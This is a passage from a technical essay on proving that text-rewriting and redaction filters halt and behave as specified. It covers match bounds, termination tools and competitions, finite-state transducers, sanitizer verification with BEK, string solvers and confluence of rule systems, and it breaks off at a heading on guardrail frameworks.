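The match-bound method of Geser and colleagues tracks how often rules have rewritten each part of the text. Every letter of the input starts with height 0. When a rule applies, each new letter gets height h + 1, where h is the lowest height among the letters the rule matched. The system is match-bounded if one fixed limit holds for the heights in every run from every text.

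In the asterisk filter, each step gives both asterisks a space on one side, and no later step removes that space. An asterisk can therefore take part in at most two steps, one on each side, and no height exceeds 2.

If heights have a limit, the filter halts. Suppose the limit is c and no right side has more than R letters. Give each letter of height h the weight (R + 1)ᶜ⁻ʰ. Each step removes at least one letter of the lowest matched height and adds at most R letters, each weighing 1/(R + 1) as much as that letter, so the total weight falls. The number of steps is therefore at most a constant times the length of the text. The rule `ab` → `bba` can take exponentially many steps, so it has no match bound. Geser and colleagues proved that an algorithm can check whether a system has a given bound, so a tool can try 1, 2, 3 and so on. Waldmann's *Automatic Termination* (2009) treats match bounds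 and matrix interpretations as two uses of the same device, a finite-state machine that calculates with weights.

Once we know that a filter halts, we can answer many questions about its output. If the list has no final rules, its possible outputs are exactly the texts that contain no rule's left side, because the filter returns any such text unchanged. These texts form a regular language, meaning that a machine with finitely many states and no other memory can recognise them. A program can therefore check whether any possible output contains a given forbidden phrase. With Zantema's rules, for example, no output has the same letter twice in a row.

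Specifications that link outputs to particular inputs are harder to verify. For example, an author may want to know that a text without an e-mail address never becomes a text with one. No algorithm can answer all questions of this kind, even for filters that always halt. A rule list can simulate a program, using up one letter of its input for each step, and write a forbidden word if the program halts before the letters run out. Such a list always halts, but it writes the word on some input made up of these letters if and only if the program halts.

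Match bounds help here too. If the rules are match-bounded and the permitted inputs form a regular language, then all the texts that the rules can reach from those inputs also form a regular language, which a program can search for forbidden outputs. This set allows for the rules being applied in any order, so it may include texts that the ordered filter would never produce. If the program finds no forbidden output, the filter is safe, but if it finds one, somebody has to check whether the filter can really produce it.

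The exact result can still depend on the order of the rules, except in systems that Kfoury calls complete. Such a system always halts, and different runs from the same text can always reach a common text. Every text then has only one possible result, so rearranging an ordered list without final rules would not change its output.

### Proving that a filter runs forever

The usual way to prove that a set of rules doesn't halt is to find a loop, which is a text that the rules turn, in one or more steps, into a text containing the original. The rule `AI` → `an AI system` has a one-step loop because its output contains `AI`. Tools can find loops by combining rules and comparing the results.

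Not every endless run contains a loop. The rules `ba` → `da`, `bd` → `db` and `ad` → `abb`, under which no text ever repeats, are an example. As an ordered list started on `aba`, they produce these texts:

| Step | Rule | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | `aba` |
| 1 | 1 | `ada` |
| 2 | 3 | `abba` |
| 3 | 1 | `abda` |
| 4 | 2 | `adba` |
| 5 | 1 | `adda` |

Between step 1 and step 5 the single `d` has become two. With any number of `d`s, rule 3 replaces the first with two `b`s, rule 2 moves them to the right, and rule 1 turns each into a `d` when it reaches the last `a`. Rule 3 applies only when no `b` is left, because any `b` gives one of the higher rules a match. A text with n `d`s between two `a`s therefore becomes one with n + 1 `d`s after exactly 2n + 2 steps, and the run never ends.

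A search for loops, where an earlier text reappears inside a later one, finds nothing in this run. Every text has exactly two `a`s, one at each end, so one text could contain another only if they were identical, and no text repeats. Proving that the filter never halts therefore requires describing a pattern that grows.

Kfoury gives a different endless run, in which the number of `b`s grows. This run applies rule 3 while `b`s remain, which the ordered filter cannot do. Kfoury reports that Geser and Zantema found two-rule systems that run forever without a loop. Whether a single rule can do so is an open question.

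### The Termination Competition

The Termination Competition tests how well these methods work in practice. Under the rules on Termination Portal's *Termination Competition 2025* (2025), a tool had 60 seconds to answer YES, NO or MAYBE, followed by a proof. It lost ten points for a wrong answer that remained after the deadline for bug fixes.

*termCOMP '26* (Frohn, 2026) reports the results of the July 2026 termination competition. The tool MnM won the standard category for string rewriting and found 131 new proofs, while Mint, Matchbox and AProVE found 9, 4 and 3. All the new proofs concern problems that Reinis Cirpons submitted in 2025, which come from a question in algebra about systems with a single equation. These results are a sign of progress on hard mathematical examples, but they don't show much about how often a checker would succeed on the simpler rules that people write for filters.

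Progress was slower in the relative category, with four new proofs. Tools in this category must show that certain rules can apply only finitely often, even when other rules may run forever. Jörg Endrullis had submitted 16 new examples meant to run forever without a loop. All tools proved that one halts, and four found a loop in another. AProVE proved, without finding a loop, that two run forever, and gave a faulty proof that one halts. The rest stayed unsolved, so tools still handle non-looping infinite runs poorly.

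A termination checker is a large program that may have bugs and produce faulty proofs. The competition therefore uses fully verified programs to certify the tools' justifications, as the University of Innsbruck's *Certificates of winners* (2025) explains. These programs only need to confirm that the matrices a tool has found satisfy the inequalities. One of them is CeTA, which its developers have proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle.

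A valid proof can fail certification if the verified checker does not support its method. Ulysse Le Huitouze and René Thiemann describe such a case in the *20th International Workshop on Termination* (WST, 2025). The system has three rules, `baaa` → `bbaa`, `abbb` → `bbba` and `abbb` → `bbaa`. In 2024 Hofbauer's tool Multum-non-Multa used five-by-five matrices to prove that it halts, but the checker CeTA could not check the proof. Le Huitouze and Thiemann formalised the missing method, and CeTA now accepts it. They also found and repaired flaws in two proofs in the original paper on matrix interpretations, though the flawed parts were not needed to prove that systems halt. In 2026 Frohn still counted many failed certificates for string rewriting, possibly because Matchbox was stopped while it was printing its proofs.

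None of the 13 categories in 2026 was for ordered lists of rules. The nearest is innermost rewriting, which applies a rule to the most deeply nested part of an expression first. When a tool treats the text `abc` as the nested expression a(b(c)), the innermost match is the one furthest to the right. If a filter has one rule, its author can reverse both sides of the rule and use a tool for innermost rewriting, which then corresponds exactly to replacing the leftmost match. This doesn't work with several rules, because the filter chooses the highest matching rule before it chooses a position. The author can then use only the tools for unordered systems, but a YES from one of them also holds for the filter.

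### Asking a language model

Another possibility is to write the filter as an ordinary program, where the code sets the order of the rules, and ask a language model whether it halts. The Meta FAIR CodeGen Team released a model with 32 billion parameters, described in *CWM* (2025), that had learned from records of running programs, including the values of the variables after each line. The training data covered more than 120 million Python functions. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model and a competitor, Qwen3, both did well on termination problems translated into Python.

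Sultan and colleagues ran a larger test on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 software verification competition SV-COMP. About two thirds of the programs halt on all inputs. The models had to predict whether a program halts and, for programs that don't, supply a graph describing an endless run, which a separate tool checked. A correct "halts" earned two points, and a correct "does not halt" earned one point if the graph was valid and none otherwise. A wrong "does not halt" lost 16 points, and a wrong "halts" lost 32.

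The researchers also asked each model ten times and counted disagreement as "unknown". These are the scores with that rule, and the share of correct "does not halt" answers in the single-answer test that came with a valid graph:

| Model | Score | Valid graphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 27.3% |

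GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON. The comparison is rough because the models and tools ran on different hardware and at different cost. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads, which run parts of their code at the same time. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

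For a filter, the most important detail is that the test let the models answer "halts", the answer an operator hopes for, without giving any proof to check. Even a predictor that is right 98 times in 100 doesn't show which two answers are wrong. Its success rate on C programs may also not hold for rule lists, especially unusual ones. Ten matching answers are some evidence, but the model may make the same mistake ten times.

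A model can contribute much more if it also supplies the proof. Sultan and colleagues recommend combining language models with symbolic proof checkers. For the rule `ab` → `bba`, a model would only have to suggest reading `a` as 3x and `b` as x + 1. Anyone can then check that the left side, 3x + 3, is greater than the right side, 3x + 2, so the proof doesn't depend on the model being reliable.

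## Redaction rules that are each applied once

A filter needs no termination proof if each of its rules scans the text once and passes the result to the next rule. Twenty such rules take twenty scans, whatever the text. Filters that redact personal data are a natural example. For many of these filters, a program can also decide questions about the output that are undecidable when rules can repeat without limit.

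### Rules and learned models in Presidio

Presidio is an open-source toolkit from Microsoft that finds and masks personal data. Presidio's *Text anonymization* describes how an analyzer first finds the passages containing this data and an anonymizer then redacts, replaces, hashes or encrypts them. deepset, which makes a framework for building applications on language models, offers Presidio as a component.

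The analyzer runs a set of recognizers, each responsible for one or more kinds of data. Some use rules, such as regular expressions, checksums and deny lists of terms that always count as personal data. According to Microsoft's documentation, developers can add context words and their own validation logic to a pattern. Other recognizers are learned, such as models that label the names of people and places in text. Presidio's March release can also use language models to find personal data (Presidio, 2026). By default, the anonymizer in deepset's component masks everything that a recognizer reports with a confidence of at least 0.35.

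The analyzer searches the original text before the anonymizer changes anything, so no recognizer reads a tag that replaced something else. A hand-written pipeline often lets each rule scan the previous rule's output instead. Here are two rules of that kind:

1. digit rule: any run of digits → `#`
2. phone rule: `+#` → `[phone]`

The order of the rules can change the output. On the text `+44 7`, the digit rule produces `+# #`, which the phone rule then turns into `[phone] #`. If the phone rule runs first, it matches nothing, and the final result is `+# #`. The order can't create a loop, because each rule runs only once. It also doesn't hinder verification, since a program can analyse either version completely.

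### Turning the rules into one machine

The theory behind this comes from linguists, who began to describe pronunciation with ordered rewrite rules in the 1960s. Kaplan and Kay (1994), in *Regular Models of Phonological Rule Systems*, give the example of an abstract sound N, which becomes m before p, b or m and n everywhere else. The rules turn "iNpractical" into "impractical" and "iNtractable" into "intractable". C. Douglas Johnson noticed in 1972 that such rules are far weaker than the similar-looking lists of rules that can run any program, because linguists did not let a rule rewrite its own output. *Forgotten Islands of Regularity in Phonology* credits Johnson with proving this both for rules applied from one end of the text to the other and for rules that replace all matches simultaneously. Kaplan and Kay made the same discovery independently and gave a general method for turning an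 ordered list of such rules into a single finite-state transducer.

A finite-state transducer is a machine with finitely many states that reads one text and writes another. Each entry in its table gives the text to write and the next state for a particular state and character. The digit rule needs two states, because the machine only has to know whether it is already inside a number:

| State | Reads | Writes | Next state |
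|---|---|---|---|
| Text | a digit | `#` | Number |
| Text | anything else | the same character | Text |
| Number | a digit | nothing | Number |
| Number | anything else | the same character | Text |

The phone rule also needs two. After a plus sign, its machine waits for the next character before writing anything:

| State | Reads | Writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | `+` | nothing | Plus |
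| Clear | anything else | the same character | Clear |
| Plus | `#` | `[phone]` | Clear |
| Plus | `+` | `+` | Plus |
| Plus | anything else | `+` and the character | Clear |
| Plus | end of text | `+` | (stops) |

To compose the machines, we run them side by side and feed everything the digit machine writes straight into the phone machine. Each state of the combined machine is a pair of states, one from each table. There are four pairs, but Number never occurs together with Plus. The digit machine writes a `#` when it enters Number, and this always sends the phone machine to Clear. That leaves three states, which we can call Text, Plus and Number:

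| State | Reads | Writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | a digit | `#` | Number |
| Text | `+` | nothing | Plus |
| Text | anything else | the same character | Text |
| Plus | a digit | `[phone]` | Number |
| Plus | `#` | `[phone]` | Text |
| Plus | `+` | `+` | Plus |
| Plus | anything else | `+` and the character | Text |
| Plus | end of text | `+` | (stops) |
| Number | a digit | nothing | Number |
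| Number | `+` | nothing | Plus |
| Number | anything else | the same character | Text |

Given `+44 7`, the combined machine writes nothing for `+`, `[phone]` for the first `4`, nothing for the second `4`, a space for the space, and `#` for `7`. It produces `[phone] #` in one scan, without writing the intermediate text `+# #`.

Some rules depend on text further ahead. A machine for e-mail addresses, for example, reads several letters before it reaches the `@`. In such cases the transducer follows more than one branch and drops those that turn out to be wrong. In Kaplan and Kay's machine, one branch writes N as m, another writes it as n, and the next letter rules one of them out.

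The ban on rewriting a rule's own output is essential. Kaplan and Kay illustrate this with a rule that may insert `ab` between an `a` and a `b`. If the rule can work on its own insertions, it turns `ab` into `aabb`, then `aaabbb`, and so on. The possible results are all texts made of `a`s followed by equally many `b`s. No finite-state machine can recognise this set, because it would have to count without limit.

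A rule that never changes its own output can still run forever if that output can trigger it again. Kaplan and Kay's example is a rule that inserts a `b` after every `b`, including those it has just inserted. A rule is guaranteed to halt if it looks for matches only in the text it received, as the two redaction rules do.

### What a program can check

The combined machine makes one move per character and possibly one more at the end, so it always halts. A real pattern matcher may still be slow if it backtracks, as one did in the Cloudflare outage of July 2019.

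A program can work out all possible outputs by ignoring what the machine reads and keeping what it writes. The result is a machine that recognises exactly the filter's outputs, which therefore form a regular language. If the digit rule runs first, the possible outputs are all the texts that contain neither a digit nor `+#`.

To check whether any output contains a banned pattern, the program pairs this machine with one that recognises texts containing the pattern. It then searches the pairs of states for a path that both machines accept. The search always ends because the number of pairs is finite. Any path it finds also gives an input that produces the banned text. If the phone rule is applied first, for example, the program would find that `+4` produces `+#`.

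A program can also check whether running the filter a second time would change anything. It composes the machine with itself and tests whether the result gives the same output as the original for every input. If the digit rule comes first, a second run never changes anything, because the first run leaves no digit and no `+#`. A second run can change the output if the phone rule comes first. For example, the first run turns `+44` into `+#`, and the second turns `+#` into `[phone]`.

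The same test can compare two filters, or a filter with a specification written as a transducer. It would show that the two orders of the redaction rules differ on `+4`, which becomes `[phone]` in one order and `+#` in the other.

Equivalence is decidable here because each machine gives one output for each input. T. V. Griffiths proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all transducers that may give several outputs for one input. An ordinary replacement function gives one result for each text, but a simplified model of it may give more. *Certified Symbolic Finite Transducers* (2025) constructs a transducer that replaces digits with "NUM" and can copy any character, including digits, before and after the match, so it may give several outputs for the same text. That is acceptable for estimating which outputs are possible, but this model can't prove that no digits remain.

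The main difficulty is that composing two machines can multiply their state counts. Ten rules with five states each could need up to 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, states, though often many combinations never occur, as with Number and Plus. Patterns that count repetitions can also need many states. Hague, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *OSTRICH2* that an ordinary finite-state machine needs 1,000 states to recognise between 1 and 1,000 repetitions of the letter a. They avoid this by adding counters to the machine.

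### Checking real web filters

In *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (2011), Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues tested the approach on web sanitizers, which escape or remove dangerous characters in users' text before a website displays it. If a sanitizer fails, an attacker may be able to submit text that other visitors' browsers run as a program, an attack called cross-site scripting.

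The researchers designed a small language, BEK, for writing sanitizers. A BEK program reads the text character by character, keeps a fixed number of yes-or-no values, and decides what to write for each character. Because these values have finitely many combinations, the program can be converted into a transducer. Ordinary transducers have trouble with large alphabets, and the Unicode class of word characters alone has 47,057 members. BEK therefore labels transitions with conditions, such as "the character is a letter", and a solver works out which conditions can hold. After the analysis, BEK can translate the program into JavaScript or C#, so the code a website runs behaves like the program the researchers checked unless the translation has bugs.

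Hooimeijer and colleagues extracted 21 sanitizers from Internet Explorer 8 and converted 17 of them to BEK by hand. Each conversion took several hours. The other four had to store a list of characters that could grow without limit, which BEK does not allow. The 17 resulting transducers had between 1 and 25 states.

The researchers then checked whether the order of the 17 sanitizers mattered. In only one of the 136 pairs could both sanitizers change the same texts, and they made the same changes to those texts. The order made no difference, assuming that the researchers had extracted the sanitizers correctly and that the server did not sanitize the text itself. The check took less than two seconds.

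"Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK" compares seven versions of HTMLEncode, a function that replaces special characters with codes so that a browser displays them as text. Three of the versions came from freelance programmers hired for the study. Translating all seven into the BEK language took about three days, and comparing them took less than a minute. Four were equivalent, while the other three differed from those four and from one another. One version failed to encode the single quotation mark, which can let an attacker break out of quoted text. Running the function a second time changed the result in all seven versions, because `&` becomes `&amp;` and then `&amp;amp;`.

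BEK also checked whether each version could output strings from a public collection of known attacks, taking 36 to 39 seconds per set of strings. None could output the attacks written for ordinary HTML. Only one version ruled out every attack aimed at the attributes inside HTML tags, while the other six ruled out 93.5%. HTMLEncode is not meant for all of these attributes, but the researchers included them because programmers sometimes use it there by mistake.

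These results cover only known attacks. An operator wants to specify that no output makes a browser run an attacker's code, but checking this would require modeling the browser itself. Hooimeijer and colleagues looked at parts of the WebKit browser engine and found functions that needed features BEK did not yet have.

### Replacements that are not known in advance

The phone rule always inserts the same tag, but some rules insert text that is unknown when the filter is checked. For example, a chatbot might replace each placeholder in the model's output with the customer's name. If the placeholder occurs twice, the filter has to copy the same name twice, which a finite-state transducer can't do for names of unlimited length.

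Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of replacement in *What Is Decidable about String Constraints with the ReplaceAll Function*. In their example, a web page has placeholders for a user's name and biography, and a malicious biography containing quotation marks and program code makes the browser run that code. To find such attacks, one writes the replacements as equations and adds the condition that the finished page matches an attack pattern. A string solver then searches for a name and biography that satisfy the equations and the condition, or proves that none exist.

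Chen and colleagues proved that this problem is decidable if the patterns are fixed regular expressions and the equations are "straight-line", meaning that each text depends only on earlier ones. A fixed list of single-pass rules always has this form. The algorithm starts with the condition on the final text and removes one replacement at a time, turning the condition on that replacement's output into separate conditions on its inputs. In the worst case, its memory use grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but polynomial memory is enough in several cases of practical interest.

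Small extensions make the problem undecidable, such as letting the pattern be an unknown text, or adding conditions on the lengths of the texts even if every pattern is a single letter. Dropping the straight-line requirement also makes it undecidable, even when all patterns and replacements are fixed texts. Chen and colleagues report this last result from earlier work by Anthony Lin and Pablo Barceló.

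Solvers have become good at string problems in general, but replace-all is still difficult for them. Hague and colleagues tested several solvers on 2,000 problems from SMT-LIB, a public collection, with a limit of 60 seconds each. The 35 problems that used replace-all had very different results:

| Solver | Solved, all 2,000 problems | Solved, 35 with replace-all |
|---|---|---|
| Z3-Noodler | 1,945 | 0 |
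| OSTRICH2 | 1,905 | 25 |
| cvc5 | 1,884 | 2 |
| Z3-alpha | 1,851 | 2 |
| Z3 | 1,825 | 2 |

Z3-Noodler did not support replace-all in that test, but it solved a replace-all problem in about 24 seconds in the 2025 solver competition, according to SMT-LIB's results. On another problem, with six replace-all operations, a variant called Z3-Noodler-Mocha found the answer in 0.3 seconds, while cvc5 and OSTRICH ran for 20 minutes without finding it. An operator may therefore have to try several solvers, and a decidable question may still go unanswered in practice.

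### Rules that need more memory, and learned recognizers

Some useful rules need more memory than a finite-state machine has. A back-reference in a pattern requires the same text to appear again, as in a rule that finds any word written twice in a row. If words can be arbitrarily long, a finite number of states cannot store the first copy. OSTRICH2 accepts back-references in the replacement but not in the pattern.

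The same difficulty arises when a rule takes its pattern from the text, for example by finding a name after "Dear" and removing it everywhere else. Pseudonyms can also require unlimited memory. tau-eval's *Source code for tau_eval.models.presidio* adapts a Presidio example that gives each distinct value a number, so that every mention of the same person gets the same tag. The program still halts after one pass, but it has to store every name it has seen. Because the text may contain any number of different names, no finite-state transducer can describe the program exactly.

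Checksums are less of a problem. To check a 16-digit payment card number, a machine needs to store only its position in the number and the last digit of a running sum, which gives at most 160 combinations.

Learned recognizers are the hardest part of a Presidio pipeline to verify because they have no written rules to analyse. The pipeline still halts if the recognizer's model does, but it may miss personal data. Microsoft warns in its documentation that every method of identifying personal data makes errors, and that there is a trade-off between missing data and flagging harmless text.

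An operator can still guarantee part of the result by running verified rules after the learned model. If the digit rule and the phone rule run last, in that order, no digit reaches the reader, even if the model leaves some in. The operator can't guarantee the same for names, because no regular expression matches all names and nothing else.

### One pass can leave what it removes

A rule that scans the text once and deletes every `ab` can still leave `ab` in the output. In `aabb`, the only match is in the middle, and deleting it joins the outer letters into a new `ab`. In the same way, deleting "secret" once from "secsecretret" leaves "secret".

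A rule that deletes each `ab` in a single pass always halts, but it guarantees nothing about its output. Every text is a possible output, including those full of `ab`s, because replacing each `ab` in a text with `aabb` produces an input that the rule turns back into the original. A check of the possible outputs would reveal this immediately.

Filters can even create new dangers. Hooimeijer and colleagues mention specially crafted web pages that were harmless until a browser's filter against cross-site scripting changed them into pages that ran an attacker's code.

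Replacing each match with a tag often prevents a new match from forming, because the tag keeps the surrounding letters apart. If the rule replaces `ab` with `[x]` instead of deleting it, `aabb` becomes `a[x]b`, which contains no `ab`. A filter that has to delete text can repeat the deletion until nothing matches, but then it is no longer a single-pass filter.

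## Deletion rules repeated until nothing matches

A filter that deletes "secret" repeatedly until it finds no match leaves nothing of "secsecretret". It always halts because each deletion shortens the text. The same is true of any list of length-reducing rules, which replace a string with a shorter one. A text of n characters allows at most n steps, or n/6 if each step deletes a six-letter word.

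A filter that always halts may still not behave as specified. Repeating the deletion rules until nothing matches guarantees one useful property, but others can be undecidable even though every run is short.

### No left side remains

If the filter stops because no rule matches, its output doesn't contain any rule's left side, including banned strings that formed when a deletion joined the text on either side of it. This holds for every repeat-until-stable filter that halts, whether or not its rules shorten the text.

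A final rule voids the guarantee, which is why the shop's filter left a second "cheap" in the text. A cap on the number of rounds can void it too. For example, a 66-character text made of "sec" eleven times followed by "ret" eleven times contains "secret" only once, in the middle, and each deletion creates the next copy. A filter that stops after ten rounds therefore outputs "secret". If every rule shortens the text, a cap of n steps for a text of n characters avoids this problem because no run can need more than n steps.

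The guarantee covers only the exact strings in the list. The filter does not change "s-e-c-r-e-t", and it turns "secretary" into "ary". A filter that deleted every character would also satisfy the guarantee, so an operator usually needs to know more about how the output depends on the input.

### Shortening rules that calculate

Even a few length-reducing rules can make the output depend on the input in complicated ways. McNaughton, Narendran and Otto (1988), in *Church-Rosser Thue systems and formal languages*, studied sets of texts that such rules can define. A text belongs to the set if, after one puts fixed markers around it and applies the rules, only a particular letter, here `Y`, remains. The rules must give the same result regardless of the order in which they are applied. These sets are called Church–Rosser languages.

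Niemann (2003), in *Church-Rosser Languages and Related Classes*, repeats an example from their article, shown here with different markers and in a different order:

1. `Faa` → `aF`
2. `F$` → `$`
3. `#aaaa` → `#aaF`
4. `#aa$` → `#a$`
5. `#a$` → `Y`

Here is the run on eight `a`s:

| Step | Rule | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | `#aaaaaaaa$` |
| 1 | 3 | `#aaFaaaa$` |
| 2 | 1 | `#aaaFaa$` |
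| 3 | 1 | `#aaaaF$` |
| 4 | 2 | `#aaaa$` |
| 5 | 3 | `#aaF$` |
| 6 | 2 | `#aa$` |
| 7 | 4 | `#a$` |
| 8 | 5 | `Y` |

The letter `F` moves through the text and halves the number of `a`s on each pass. With six `a`s, the first pass leaves three, and the filter stops at `#aaa$` because no rule matches. The result is `Y` exactly when the number of `a`s is a power of two. No finite-state machine can recognise the powers of two, so the methods for single-pass rules cannot describe this filter.

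### Undecidable behaviour without endless runs

An operator can check whether one input leads to a particular output by running the filter. Whether at least one permitted input does so is undecidable, even if every rule shortens the text. This result requires the operator to restrict the inputs, for example to texts without the filter's internal markers. If all texts are permitted, the answer is trivial, because any text that contains no rule's left side is its own output.

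The rules that simulate a Turing machine do not shorten the text, so the proof needs a way to pay for each step. Campbell (2026), in *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting*, puts padding into the input, which the filter uses up as fuel. In a simplified version with `f` as the padding, the rule `R1f` → `1R` moves a head in state R past a 1 and consumes one `f`:

- `#R1f1f$`
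- `#1R1f$`
- `#11R$`

A head that moves back and forth needs much more padding, since each crossing uses up about half the padding it passes. A computation that halts needs only a finite amount, so some input has enough, but no input has enough for a computation that never halts. So a filter that outputs "accept" when the simulated computation halts can produce "accept" from some input if and only if that computation halts. An algorithm that could tell whether "accept" is a possible output would solve the halting problem.

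The proof must also cover inputs in which the padding or the data are in the wrong place. Campbell's rules first scan the input to check its layout, and the run gets stuck if the layout is wrong. The program they simulate keeps its data in two counters, which are enough for any computation.

Niemann obtains a similar result for rules that only delete. Each right side is a continuous part of the left side, so a step removes letters but never writes new ones. The input has to contain a transcript of the computation, with the result of each step already written in brackets. For the head that moves past a 1, the rule is `[1R]R1` → `1R`. It compares the bracketed result with the current state and letter, then deletes the brackets and the old text:

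- `#[1R]R11$`
- `#1R1$`

If the transcript contains a wrong result, no rule matches it and the run cannot reach the accepting text. Other rules move each bracket to where the head is by deleting a letter on the bracket's right and uncovering a spare copy on its left, which the input must also supply. A finite-state machine can recognise the layout of these inputs, but whether any of them leads to the accepting text is undecidable, because that happens exactly when the simulated machine accepts some input.

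### Deleting the whole match

Niemann's rules all keep at least two letters of what they match. If a filter instead deletes banned phrases completely, a program can determine much more about it.

Kfoury calls a rule monadic if its right side has at most one letter. Ronald Book, Matthias Jantzen and Celia Wrathall showed in 1982 that if the permitted inputs form a regular language, so do all the texts that monadic rules can produce from them, including the intermediate ones.

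To find these texts, a program starts with a finite-state machine that recognises the permitted inputs. Whenever the machine can get from one state to another by reading a rule's left side, the program adds an arrow from the first state to the second, labelled with the rule's right side. If the right side is empty, the machine can follow the arrow without reading anything. When every right side is empty or a single letter, the program never needs a new state, so it eventually runs out of arrows to add. A longer right side would need new states in between, which could create new matches and require still more states.

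For example, suppose a filter deletes empty brackets with the rule `()` → nothing. The permitted inputs consist of `sec`, any number of opening brackets, at least one closing bracket, and `ret`. None of them contains "secret". The machine starts in state 1 and accepts in state 4:

| From | Reads | To | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sec` | 2 | |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | |
| 2 | `)` | 3 | |
| 3 | `)` | 3 | |
| 3 | `ret` | 4 | |
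| 2 | nothing | 3 | added |

The original machine can read `()` on the way from state 2 to state 3, so the program adds the last arrow. The enlarged machine accepts "secret", which means the filter can produce this word from a permitted input. The shortest such input is `sec()ret`.

If the author adds the rule `secret` → nothing, the program adds an arrow from state 1 to state 4 that reads nothing. It then finds the outputs by keeping only the texts that contain no rule's left side. These are the empty text and all texts in which one or more brackets of the same kind stand between `sec` and `ret`.

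The same method can check whether a deletion filter ever turns a text without an e-mail address into a text with one, if a regular expression defines what counts as an address.

A replacement such as `[rival]` has more than one letter, but the filter's author can often work around this by having the repeated rules insert a single reserved character, which a final scan replaces with the full tag. The program first computes which texts can reach that scan, then analyses the scan as a finite-state transducer.

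A finite-state transducer cannot carry out repeated deletion in general. For example, repeatedly deleting `()` from a row of opening brackets followed by a row of closing brackets leaves nothing exactly when the rows are equally long, and no finite-state machine can check that for rows of any length.

Match-bounded rules also preserve regularity, but they need not be monadic, as the asterisk rule shows. The monadic rule `aa` → `a` has no match bound, because it can merge neighbouring letters in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, so that a text of 2ᵏ letters can reach height k.

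### Texts that absorb what comes before them

Akçam, Hono and colleagues (2021), in *On Problems Dual to Unification*, call a rule dwindling if its right side is a proper prefix of its left side, as in `abc` → `ab`. They study the fixed-point problem, which is to decide whether, for a given string, some text gives the same filter result with or without that string in front. Dwindling rules fall between monadic rules and length-reducing rules in general.

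Suppose an operator puts `[note]` in front of every message, and the filter removes duplicates with the dwindling rule `[note][note]` → `[note]`. If a message already begins with `[note]`, the filter reduces the two copies to one, so the reader cannot tell whether the operator added anything.

A related problem is whether two given beginnings can have a common continuation that makes the filter's results the same. The answers depend on the form of the rules, assuming in every case that the rules always halt and that their order does not affect the result:

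| Rules | One beginning absorbed | Two beginnings made the same |
|---|---|---|
| No further restriction | undecidable | undecidable |
| Length-reducing | NP-complete | undecidable |
| Dwindling | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Monadic | polynomial time | polynomial time |

Here NP-complete means that a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. The second column shows again that length-reducing rules can have undecidable behaviour, even when they are dwindling and their order makes no difference.

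### When the order of the rules matters

Suppose a filter has one rule that deletes "New York" and another that deletes "York Times". The first rule turns "New York Times" into "Times", and the second turns it into "New". Kfoury gives an abstract version with the rules `ab` → `c` and `bc` → `d`. The text `abc` becomes `cc` if the first rule acts on it and `ad` if the second does, and no rule applies to either result.

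Such conflicts cannot arise in a complete system because it is confluent, meaning that different runs from the same text can always be continued to a common text.

For rules that always halt, a program can test confluence by checking where their left sides overlap. Two left sides overlap if the end of one is the beginning of the other, or if one contains the other. For each overlap, the program finds the shortest text in which it occurs and applies each of the two rules to that text separately. The two results are called a critical pair. The program then keeps applying rules to each result until none matches. The rules are confluent exactly when the two results in every critical pair end as the same text. There are only finitely many overlaps, and for length-reducing rules the test takes polynomial time. Rules whose left sides never overlap, such as the five that recognise powers of two,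 pass automatically.

In Kfoury's example the only overlap is `abc`, and the test fails because `abc` can end as either `cc` or `ad`. Adding the rule `ad` → `cc` fixes this, since `abc` then always ends as `cc`, and it creates no new overlaps. The enlarged system still halts because the new rule removes an `a` without changing the length, and no rule creates an `a`. However, the filter now also rewrites any `ad` that was already in the input.

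A rule list can fail the test even when reordering it would change nothing. The single rule `aba` → `b` can turn `ababa` into `bba` or `abb`, depending on which match it replaces. An ordered filter always replaces the leftmost match, so it produces `bba`.

Confluence also allows a faster program. A filter that returns to the start of the text after every step may need time proportional to the square of the text's length. Ó Dúnlaing and Schluter (2007), in *Remarks on Jurdziński and Loryś' proof that palindromes are not a Church-Rosser language*, credit Book with a method that takes linear time for confluent length-reducing rules. The program keeps the text it has read on one stack and the unread text on another. When the first stack ends in a rule's left side, the program removes that side, puts the rule's right side on the unread stack and continues. Niemann and Otto (2005), in *The Church-Rosser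 languages are the deterministic variants of the growing context-sensitive languages*, proved that shrinking deterministic two-stack machines, which work similarly, recognise exactly the Church–Rosser languages.

The overlap test depends on the text having two ends, as the text in an output filter does. Campbell proved that confluence is undecidable for length-reducing rules on circular texts, where the last letter is next to the first. This holds even if the only letters are 0 and 1 and no rule has an empty right side.

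Campbell uses the rule `aba` → `b` to show why the test fails. The overlap `ababa` can become `bba` or `abb`, which are the same text on a circle, so it causes no conflict. But the longer circle `ababaab` can become `bbaab`, to which the rule does not apply, or `abbab`. In `abbab`, the last two letters and the first form a new `aba`, so the rule applies again and leaves `bbb`. Two replacements that give the same result on the shorter text can therefore lead to different results on a longer circle, because one of them can create a match that runs from the end of the text back to its start.

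The undecidability proof uses the padded inputs again. At the start of a run, the rules allow a choice between two marks, 0 and 1, and then carry out the same simulation. If the simulation accepts, the mark remains in the result, so the two choices lead to different texts. If it rejects, both lead to the same text. Campbell adds rules that give every badly formed circle a single result, so the system is confluent if and only if the simulation accepts no input. A program that tries all circles in order of length will eventually find a conflict if there is one, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that there is none.

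## Guardrail frameworks that loop, and what a cap guarantees

Repeated deletion ends because each deletion shortens the text. Some guardrail frameworks also repeat their work until an answer passes, but their steps can lengthen or replace the text. A fixed cap on the number of repetitions guarantees that they halt, but the reader may receive whatever the filter had produced when it ran out of attempts.

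### What the frameworks repeat

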